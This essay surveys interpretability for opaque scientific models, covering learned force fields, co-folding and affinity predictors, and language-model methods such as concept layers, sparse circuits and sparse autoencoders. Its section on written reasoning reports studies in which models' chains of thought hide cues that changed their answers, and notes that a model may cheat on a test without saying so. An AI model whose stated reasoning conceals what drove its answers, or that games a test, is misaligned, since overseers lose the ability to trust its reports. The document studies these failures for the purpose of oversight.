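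If staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones everywhere researchers can collect data, testing at new hospitals won't show whether a network relies on the patient's position or the lungs. Networks of either kind would make identical predictions on all available data, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers need an image of a sick patient in the position of a healthy one, which they could get, for instance, by editing an image or visiting a ward that positions everyone the same way. But to do that, they must already suspect that position matters.

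The third case is a model that is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature. It may still work differently from nature, since many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Tan and colleagues mention a less extreme example, in which Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the orbits of planets. The networks made accurate predictions, but symbolic regression on those predictions found different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation, so a faithful explanation of the networks would be wrong about gravity.

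Averaging explanations over many networks, as Zhu and colleagues did, removes errors that differ between networks. It wouldn't remove the reliance on patient position, because all ten networks could learn that misleading feature from the same data.

Oh and Jin consider the reply that researchers could build the right causal structure into the model before training. A faithful explanation would then describe the real structure, but only because the researchers had put it there. The explanation can't show that this structure is right, so they would need independent evidence for it. They would also need such evidence for the steps they leave the network to learn, which may still work differently from the real ones.

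Oh and Jin conclude that an accurate model and a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided other evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously. Scientists need more, such as an experiment or an established theory, to claim that it does work that way. Oh and Jin leave open how much corroboration is enough. They also observe that careful scientists already work like this and would not publish a mechanism based on an attribution score.

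Oh and Jin direct their argument at post hoc methods, but it seems to apply equally to self-explaining models. For example, the asthma term in the 2015 pneumonia model was perfectly faithful to the model but misleading about the disease.

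## Opaque models that produce results experts can read

The chest X-ray networks returned only a score, so anyone who wanted to know more needed a post hoc method. Some opaque models in chemistry return a trajectory or a three-dimensional structure, which a chemist can reason about like the output of a simulation. The chemist still can't read the calculation that produced it, and can easily mistake an explanation of the output for an explanation of how the model arrived at it.

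### Learned force fields

A conventional force field calculates energy by adding up terms for springs, contacts and charges. A learned force field replaces that formula with a neural network trained on arrangements of atoms, with energies and often forces from quantum calculations. As *Learning potential energy surfaces of hydrogen atom transfer reactions in peptides* explains, nobody has to assume the form of the energy in advance, so the network can also describe reactions. The trypsin simulation could not describe them because its springs, which represent chemical bonds, could never break.

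Behler and Parrinello introduced a design in 2007 that is still a mainstay, according to *The CP2K Program Package Made Simple*. It writes the total energy as a sum over atoms:

E = E₁(G₁) + E₂(G₂) + …

Gᵢ is a list of numbers that describes the distances and angles around atom i, and a network converts it into an energy Eᵢ. Each list covers only a small neighbourhood, so researchers can apply a network trained on small molecules to much larger systems, as *Scalable hybrid deep neural networks/polarizable potentials biomolecular simulations including long-range effects* points out.

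The rest of the simulation stays the same. It still uses Newton's second law to compute motion from forces, and it produces a trajectory. A chemist can measure distances in it, count water molecules, calculate free energies, or freeze a pocket to see whether a barrier remains. Most of the explanation of why dasatinib pauses outside Src would still hold.

The network gives the chemist only the total force on each atom, not the separate forces that make it up. The energies Eᵢ don't provide this breakdown either, because training fixes only their sum. If a carbon and an oxygen atom have a total energy of −10, a split of −6 and −4 fits the data as well as −9 and −1. Some tests also become harder. In a conventional force field, a chemist can set one charge to zero without changing anything else. A Behler–Parrinello-type network has no charge to set, and swapping in a different atom changes the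 atom's size as well as its charge.

This loss may matter less than it seems. The conventional formula is split into springs and charges, but the quantum calculation that the network imitates has no such split. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a surrogate, a fast model trained to reproduce a slower one, doesn't need to be very interpretable if its outputs match. It still needs to be explainable, which it can be if scientists understand the original model and test the surrogate in limiting cases. For example, a force field should make two atoms repel when they are pushed very close together.

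Learned force fields can also be accurate enough for studies of drug binding. *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (2026) describes one called Garnet. Garnet had an average error of 1.66 kcal/mol in calculations of how small changes to a drug affect its binding to eight proteins. The error was 1.50 for standard open-source software and 1.15 for the commercial program FEP+.

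### Splitting a network's energy into pairs and triplets

Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, tried to recover something like the separate terms of a conventional force field. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post hoc method that works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs to each layer in turn. Their networks pass information between neighbouring particles, so each share belongs to a path through one or more particles. Adding up the shares for all the paths that involve the same two particles gives that pair's contribution, and the contributions of triplets are calculated in the same way.

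They applied this to liquid methane and liquid water, with each molecule simplified to a single bead. In both liquids, pairs of beads repelled each other strongly at short distances. Triplets contributed almost nothing in methane but a lot in water. This makes chemical sense because water molecules form hydrogen bonds in particular directions, so the position of a third molecule matters.

Two networks with different designs gave similar results, which is encouraging, although both had learned from the same data. A separate test that doesn't rely on the relevance method is more convincing. A model fitted with only forces between pairs reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between neighbouring molecules in water wrong, so triplets are necessary for water.

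The method also exposed a flaw in one of the methane networks, although simulations with that network looked normal. The molecules in a few triplets attracted each other at a distance where they should repel. Such arrangements were very rare in the training data.

Bonneau and colleagues then studied a 39-amino-acid piece of the protein NTL9, with one bead per amino acid. When they replaced a water-avoiding amino acid at position 4 with a polar one, contacts in the network between that position and its water-avoiding neighbours became less stable. Laboratory experiments had already shown that the original amino acid helps hold the folded protein together.

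These contributions are less informative than the terms of a conventional force field. They don't add up exactly to the energy, because the method is only approximate for these networks, so the researchers give them no units. A chemist can learn that a contact is stabilising, but not by how many kcal/mol. The beads also account for the effects of the surrounding water, so an apparent attraction between two amino acids may partly be due to water. The researchers deliberately chose systems that were already well understood, so they have not yet shown that the method can explain an unfamiliar one.

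A more direct approach is to use the network to compute the energy of an isolated pair, then subtract the energies of the two single beads. Bonneau and colleagues tried this and got noisy, uninformative results. The networks had been trained on dense liquids, where no pair is ever isolated.

Lederer's doctoral thesis, *Structural interpretability for deep learning in quantum chemistry* (2025), combines the relevance method with two other ideas. The first is to divide molecules into chemical groups according to how the network represents each atom's surroundings, which can help find collective variables for a reaction. The second is to use a learned force field to work out a molecule's shape while the tip of a scanning probe microscope moves it, which experimenters could previously do only "almost blindly". The network can remain opaque in that case because the aim is to explain the experiment.

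### Structures that look right

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, can also predict where a drug sits in the protein, which researchers call co-folding. The output looks like a crystal structure, and a chemist can reason about it in the same way.

It is often accurate too. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%. A conventional docking program, which fits a molecule into a known protein structure and scores the fit with a quick formula, reached about 60%.

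ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, binds to an enzyme called CDK2. All four co-folding models place ATP in roughly the right position. A chemist looking at the prediction would probably explain it by charge, since ATP's phosphate groups are negative and several amino acids in the enzyme's binding pocket are positive.

Masters and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions depend on such interactions. They identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and changed all of them at once, in three ways. They also used a form of metadynamics simulation to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

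| Change to the 11 amino acids | Time bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP 0.2 to 2.2 Å from its true position |
| All to glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Same binding position in all four |
| All to phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Still drawn to the pocket; ATP entirely inside it in two |
| Each to one with very different properties | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, with overlapping atoms in several predictions |

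The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and stayed bound for much of the simulation. The models failed more clearly on the other two changes, where they put ATP in places with no room for it or nothing to hold it.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor that was not in that data. Three of the four models again predicted almost the same position after every change, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with altered pockets. Among its more confident predictions, 78% placed the drug correctly in the original proteins, and 42% to 52% still placed it in the original position after the changes. Many predictions did change, but more than half of the correct placements remained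 even though the pocket had been destroyed.

Changing the bound molecule gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, the molecule was never in its original position in simulations. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket only at the highest charge, and the other two models hardly moved it. The researchers also added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks its hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, compared with 6% with two.

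They suggest a simple reason for the failures. Most of these models search databases for related proteins and use the results as input. Changing 11 amino acids in a protein very likely doesn't change which relatives are closest, so the models still receive much of the same input.

The chemist's explanation can therefore be right about CDK2 but wrong about the model. Positive amino acids help hold ATP in the real enzyme, but the models put ATP in the same place when those amino acids were gone, so the amino acids can't have been essential to the prediction. Lamens and Bajorath call models that are right for reasons other than the assumed ones "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that people wrongly believed could count. Looking at the structure more closely would not reveal the problem, because the structure is the same however the model arrived at it. In a simulation, by contrast, the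 attraction between the charges is part of the calculation that keeps the drug in place.

These tests were extreme, though. Natural proteins don't have pockets lined with 11 phenylalanines, so a model could ignore the side chains in such a pocket and still make some use of them in ordinary proteins.

Gambhir and colleagues suggest that such models are partly explainable. AlphaFold's design draws on correlated mutations across related proteins, which biochemists can cite to explain why its predictions work. Gambhir and colleagues even conjecture that any model with real predictive value must have something explainable about it.

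The altered pockets partly support this view, because someone who knows that the model relies on related proteins can predict that it will respond too little to a changed pocket. But evolutionary history explains the protein's shape much better than the drug's position, because most drugs are synthetic and the protein's ancestors were never exposed to them.

A readable structure also lets chemists catch some errors themselves. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, tested Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on 38,482 compounds for two proteins. Among the 100 compounds it ranked highest for each protein, 28 for one and 30 for the other had atoms in positions that implied the wrong chemical bonds, such as a flat aromatic ring where the compound has a flexible one. The model's confidence did not help identify bad structures, because it was above 0.8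 for every compound, including the roughly 11% for one protein that the model placed well away from the known pocket.

### Learned and simulated binding strength

Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a drug binds. Free energy perturbation, the method that gradually turns one chemical group into another, takes hours of computing per compound and needs a good starting structure. Boltz-2 takes around a minute and needs only the protein's sequence, which atoms the drug contains and how they are bonded. It learned from about 1.2 million measured binding strengths.

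The OpenFE benchmark contains 873 measurements on 39 proteins. The figures below are average correlations between predicted and measured strength within each series of related compounds, where 1 is perfect. The first three come from *RUBY* (2026), Genesis Molecular AI's report on its own model, and the rest come from *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Correlation | What an expert can inspect besides the number |
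|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 0.74 | No drug position, though a related model can supply one |
| IsoDDE | 0.73 | Method not disclosed |
| FEP+ (simulation) | 0.72 | Trajectories of the drug, protein and water |
| STORM | 0.58 | No structure |
| Boltz-2 | 0.57 | A predicted structure |
| Networks that receive no information about the protein | 0.51 | No structure |

The best learned predictors now match simulation on this benchmark. Ruby's developers removed proteins similar to the test proteins from its public training data and used only measurements from before 2023. But Ruby also trained on private data, and IsoDDE's training data are undisclosed, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how closely the test resembles the data either model trained on.

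STORM, in the lower half of the table, combines 15 small networks that receive lists of a molecule's chemical features and, in most cases, a few labels for the protein. It uses no three-dimensional information, yet it matches Boltz-2 on three benchmarks and beats it on a fourth, taking 18 millionths of a second per compound. Even networks given no information about the protein reach 0.51. A high score is therefore no evidence that the number a model predicts depends on how the drug fits the pocket, even when the model also produces a structure showing that fit.

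Rich, Dodda and Price (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Affinity Prediction Methods on Novel Lead Optimization Data*, provide a closer comparison by testing methods on 43 recently disclosed compounds that block the enzyme 15-PGDH. The table shows how well each method ranked the compounds, again with 1 as perfect. Vina is a quick docking formula, and the last column ranks compounds by size.

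| Compounds | FEP+ | Boltz-2 | Vina | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the core (18) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Growth into a new part of the pocket (13) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.57 | −0.44 |
| Replacement of one chemical group (12) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| All 43 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Boltz-2 did well on compounds that resemble published ones. In the second group, chemists had extended a known compound into a region occupied by water, and some of the new compounds were up to 500 times more potent than the original. Boltz-2 predicted that none of them would be more potent, so a chemist who relied on it would not have made them.

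The simulations also supplied an explanation. Some of the new compounds pushed the water out, while others shifted slightly and bonded with it. An expert can see this in the trajectory and test the explanation, as Mondal and colleagues did for Src.

Boltz-2's structures can't explain its predicted strengths in this way. When the researchers ran it again with a different random seed, part of the molecule flipped over in some predictions, yet the predicted strength of those compounds changed by less than 0.05 log units, or about 12%. The position of that part therefore hardly affects the predicted strength. The simulation could compare the two positions, and free energy calculations confirmed that the original one was more stable for several compounds.

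This comparison favours simulation somewhat, because chemists originally chose the second group with a model trained on FEP+ results. Two of the three authors also work at Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company. The groups are small, and the difference between FEP+ and Boltz-2 is statistically significant only when all 43 compounds are combined. *Evaluating molecular docking for binding affinity predictions* independently supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It reports that, for four well-studied proteins, free energy calculations accounted for 56% of the variation in binding strength, Boltz-2 for 38%, and a carefully tuned docking program for 43%.

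Simulation doesn't always predict binding strength better than Boltz-2. Wan and colleagues compared Boltz-2 with ESMACS, a faster and more approximate kind of simulation that replaces water with a continuous medium in its energy calculation. For the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, the binding strengths predicted by the two methods were uncorrelated. But on more than 1,000 compounds with laboratory measurements for the protein TNKS2, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measurements, compared with 0.23 for ESMACS.

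Wan and colleagues blame the data, because different laboratories' measurements of the same compound often disagree. They suspect that Boltz-2 fits this noise or has memorized similar compounds. Memorization is plausible, since even the compounds published after its training closely resemble older ones. Noise is a weaker excuse for the simulation's results, because both methods were tested against the same measurements. For compounds like these, Boltz-2 is the better choice for a chemist who only needs a ranking.

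It is also unclear how much Boltz-2's predictions depend on the protein. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes tests in which they were insensitive to mutations in the binding site. But *BoltzOmics* found average correlations with experiment of 0.48 to 0.60 for mutant proteins, compared with about 0.40 or less for docking. Boltz-2 did much better on the normal proteins, at about 0.75. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* found a correlation of about 0.81 across a panel of enzymes and their mutants, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that ignored the protein and predicted each drug's average strength.

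So the number does seem to depend on the protein, at least for well-studied families. But a chemist still can't tell from this which contact in the predicted structure matters. To find out, the chemist can start a simulation from the structure. Wan and colleagues did this for the 200 top-ranked compounds, running one set of simulations from Boltz-2's structures and another from docked ones. The docked structures gave stronger binding in 66 of 100 cases for one protein and 60 of 100 for the other, which suggests that many of Boltz-2's positions were not the best available.

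## Language models: built-in concepts and written reasoning

A language model's output is easier to read than a protein structure predicted by Boltz-2, but a chemist can check the structure by simulation, and nobody has an equivalent way to simulate why one sentence should follow another.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it has to fill, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Anyone can read the input tokens, so they meet the first condition for a self-explaining model. But nobody can follow the billions of multiplications that turn them into scores, and there is no agreed theory to judge those multiplications by, such as a theory that specifies how much the word "river" should raise the score of "bank".

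A language model also does many tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering medical questions, and a list of concepts that suits one task may be useless for the others. Caruana and colleagues could examine 46 features because they had a single question about pneumonia.

### Steerling-8B

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs tried to solve this with a very long list. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and fills in missing tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

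They built the list of concepts before training the model:

1. An existing language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages of text. For example, it gave a passage about rare Pokémon the tags "video-games" and "random-generation", among others.
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings.
3. The language model scored the groups for coherence, and the researchers dropped the weak ones. It then named the rest and helped merge near-duplicates.
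4. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to text, and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

The final library has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, and 38% belong to science. About 80 describe tone. The labels are rough. On new passages, a language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

In an ordinary language model, the network ends with a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The score of a token y is h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

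h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each with its own vector and an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over concepts that have no names, and ε is the remainder. The score splits in the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 3.5. The concept "football" would add 2 to the score at full strength, but its activation is 0.9, so it adds 1.8. Other named concepts add 0.2, the unnamed ones add 1.2 and the remainder adds 0.3, which brings the total to exactly 3.5.

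The split would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing, because ε is the remainder after the other two parts are subtracted. If someone replaced the activations with random numbers and recalculated ε, the terms would still add up to 3.5. The self-explaining networks of 2018 had the same weakness, and in both cases training has to give the concepts their meaning. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to predict the concept labels, penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and randomly dropped the remainder during training so that the model would rely on it less. They also tried removing the remainder entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

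### The unnamed part

The model has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each prediction. The unnamed ones learn to represent whatever the named ones miss, and a reader has no label for them.

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each score comes from concepts instead of the remainder:

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

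On average, concepts contribute 88% of a prediction in the base model and 89% in the version trained to follow instructions. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If a model's named concepts contributed nothing, its unnamed concepts contributed 9 and the remainder contributed 1, it would score 90%. So the 88% doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can read.

The named part can also leak, as in earlier concept bottlenecks. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender.

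Even a perfect list of concepts would explain only the last step. Suppose the model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The list might show a large contribution from "Australian cities", but that concept would probably support "Canberra" about as well. The cause of the error lies in the network that produced h. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

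Steerling-8B also comes with two other kinds of explanation. The first scores each input token by how the output changes as that token goes from masked to present. Masking is a sensible baseline because the model was trained on masked text, whereas many of the altered inputs in LIME and SHAP are unlike a model's training data. But the method also passes through blends of a masked and a real token, which the model was not trained on. The second retrieves training passages similar to the output, and the developers don't claim that these passages caused it.

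### The cost of the concept layer

To find out whether the concept layer makes a model worse, the researchers trained two types of model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in masked tokens. They trained each type with and without the layer, at four computing budgets and in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They then fitted a curve to the loss, or prediction error, of the best model at each budget C:

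loss = a × C^α

For left-to-right models, ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 13% without the layer (α = −0.060) and 15% with it (α = −0.070). For the other type, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. The researchers attribute the faster improvement with the layer to the smallest models, where it makes up as much as 89% of the parameters and worsens performance. It makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale.

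The evidence suggests that the penalty doesn't grow with computing power, but over a narrower range than they claim. They describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list for models with the layer differ by a factor of about 30. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more than the largest of those budgets. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. Measuring the penalty directly at full size would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same data.

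Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other groups' models of similar size. The table gives each base model's average score on seven standard tests and each instruction-following version's average score on six.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
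| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the other base models, which average 57.8 and were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, the gap widens to about 26%. It is hard to say how much of either gap is due to the concept layer. Some is probably due to less training, and some may be due to mistakes unrelated to the layer. For example, the developers found they had masked too much text late in the main training run, which lowered the model's scores on general knowledge. They recovered much of the loss in a later stage.

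These models are all small and much less capable than the best models of 2026. The comparison shows that a concept layer can work in a usable language model, but not that the strongest models could have one without losing much performance.

### Whether people can read the concepts

Because a language model had named the concepts, the developers checked whether the names made sense to people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label:

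lift = frequency of the word in those passages / frequency of the word overall

If "offside" makes up one in 1,000 words in passages about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were incoherent in 17%, and were borderline in the rest.

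Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This is decent evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but it doesn't test what the concepts do inside Steerling-8B. To test that, the developers had a language model rate how well each name fits the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit.

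They also report an average error of 0.002 in detecting concepts, but an error this low is easy to reach because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. Their labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage, and a model that always gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have an error of about 0.002.

A more direct test is to add a concept's vector to the hidden states and see whether the text changes accordingly. After the main training run, this failed for about a third of the concepts at any strength the researchers tried. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. On scales from 0 to 2, the finished model scored 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for the quality of its text. Describing the concept in the prompt had given 0.91 and 1.59 with the earlier version. So the concepts influence the output, but adding their vectors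 makes the writing worse.

Guide Labs designed and ran all of these tests. It did not ask people in any of them to use the explanations to predict the model's answers or catch its mistakes.

### Networks with most connections removed

Steerling-8B leaves the main network opaque and makes the last step readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself readable. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part of the network had few connections to trace.

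They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. At equal accuracy, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

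One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
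4. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A second circuit determines whether to close one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore predicted, correctly, that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had looked for is much better evidence for an explanation than a sensible-looking diagram.

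Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team did this for only three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple. In larger circuits, some parts still did several jobs at once.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

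The OpenAI group also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This method could eventually help explain existing models, but the sparse model would then be a surrogate, and people would have to check how well it matched the model it was meant to explain.

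Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey designs like these. They call a design intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of the calculation, so that changing them changes the output. They sort such designs into five families:

- functions with a clear mathematical form, such as additive models
- internal quantities that match named concepts
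- representations that separate into independent parts
- separate modules, with a mechanism that chooses which to use
- sparsity that leads the network to organise itself into small circuits

The weight-sparse transformers belong to the last family. The survey covers work up to late 2025 and doesn't discuss Steerling-8B. That model fits best in the second family, among the hybrid concept bottlenecks that let some information bypass the named concepts. The survey classifies hybrids as intrinsic but says that they give up some faithfulness for capability. It also says that most intrinsic designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale. Steerling-8B partly fills that gap, but only by explaining much less of its calculation than a sparse circuit does.

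### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is appealing as a self-explanation because it is in plain language and covers any task. It can also be part of the calculation, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes more. But ordinary training does not ensure that the text is a complete or accurate account of what the network computes.

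Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is 408. A tester can change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 418, it was using the written steps. If it still answers 408, it got the answer some other way, even though every step it originally wrote was correct. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind at Anthropic in 2023 and found that models relied on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, and that larger models relied on it less on most tasks.

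Another test is to add a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting that the user favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

Newer models trained specifically to reason do better, but their written reasoning still often omits what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

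Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. The model must then do some of the calculation in the text, so a reader can learn something from it. This advantage is shrinking because the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

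*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes three ways people oversee AI systems: auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A model's written reasoning can help with this oversight. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, that is a good reason to investigate, but it may still cheat without writing anything of the kind.

### Sparse autoencoders

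Researchers can also examine a trained model's internal state without relying on what the model writes. The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret individually because the state can represent more concepts than it has numbers. Suppose the state has two numbers and the model represents three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number then changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning.

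A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. It rewrites each hidden state h as a sum of many possible directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with few of them active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In a common version, training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the size of the activations f. In the example above, the state (1, 0) needs only the first direction. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge this way.

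Like Steerling-8B's split, the result is a sum of concepts plus some leftover error. But Guide Labs chose the concept names first and trained the whole model to use them, while an autoencoder searches for concepts in a model that wasn't trained to keep them separate. The autoencoder can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to list, and it works on existing models with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to retrain them.

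Its findings are also less certain. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points find different sets of concepts in the same model, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some standard tests. They have an interest in the alternative, but the first problem is still serious, because if two autoencoders divide the same hidden state differently, at least one is probably not showing the units the model uses.

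Circuits made from these concepts can also be far too large for a person to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier work that needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Their own circuit has only nine connections, but comparing the two isn't fair because theirs does a very simple task in a model designed to be readable.

A researcher can test a direction by strengthening or removing it and observing how the output changes. If removing the direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" stops the model from mentioning the bridge, the direction affects that behaviour. The test can't show that the label covers everything the direction represents, or that the model has no other way to produce the same answer.

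The methods can still be useful together. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer to an exam question, but its written reasoning never mentions the hint. An autoencoder might show that a direction associated with hints was active, which would give a researcher reason to suspect that the hint changed the answer. The researcher could then test this, without interpreting the model's internals, by deleting the hint and asking the question again several times.

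## How the task decides between the two routes

A language model has so many tasks that no single list of concepts suits them all. Most other prediction models have only one task, so people can design a self-explaining model around it. This takes work, because a rule list that works well for loans is no use for photographs. Post hoc methods largely avoid that work. LIME, for example, can explain a text classifier or an image classifier with only a small change in how it alters the input.

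According to *Explaining Predictions*, self-explaining models depend heavily on the task. The chapter cites the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues for this claim, but the tutorial contains no argument for it. The tutorial covers only post hoc methods and mostly doesn't discuss the field of application. Its most relevant passage gives advice on choosing settings for a post hoc method. When it is hard to judge whether an explanation is good, researchers can reuse settings that work on a similar but easier task. For example, they can apply settings chosen for handwritten digits to other handwritten characters.

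In *Beyond Explainability*, a 2025 conference talk, Cybinski and Dawid conclude from their work in physics that the most insightful interpretable models for data other than tables are "largely task-dependent".

### Constraints that come from the field

Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of an interpretable model. Usually, it is a model whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain. The constraint might be that the output can only rise as a certain input rises, that contributions add up, or that the model obeys a physical law. For tabular data, limiting the number of features often helps, because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

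For a credit score, one sensible constraint is that an extra missed payment should never lower the predicted risk. Another comes from how lenders use the score. Suppose a lender has to justify refusals but not approvals. Rudin suggests a model that refuses a loan if any one of a list of conditions holds, for example:

- The credit history is short and includes at least one bad account.
- There are at least four bad accounts.
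- There is a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments.

Even if the list contained hundreds of conditions, the lender would need to show an applicant only one that applies. That condition is an exact and sufficient reason for the refusal, but others may also apply, so an applicant who fixes it could be refused again.

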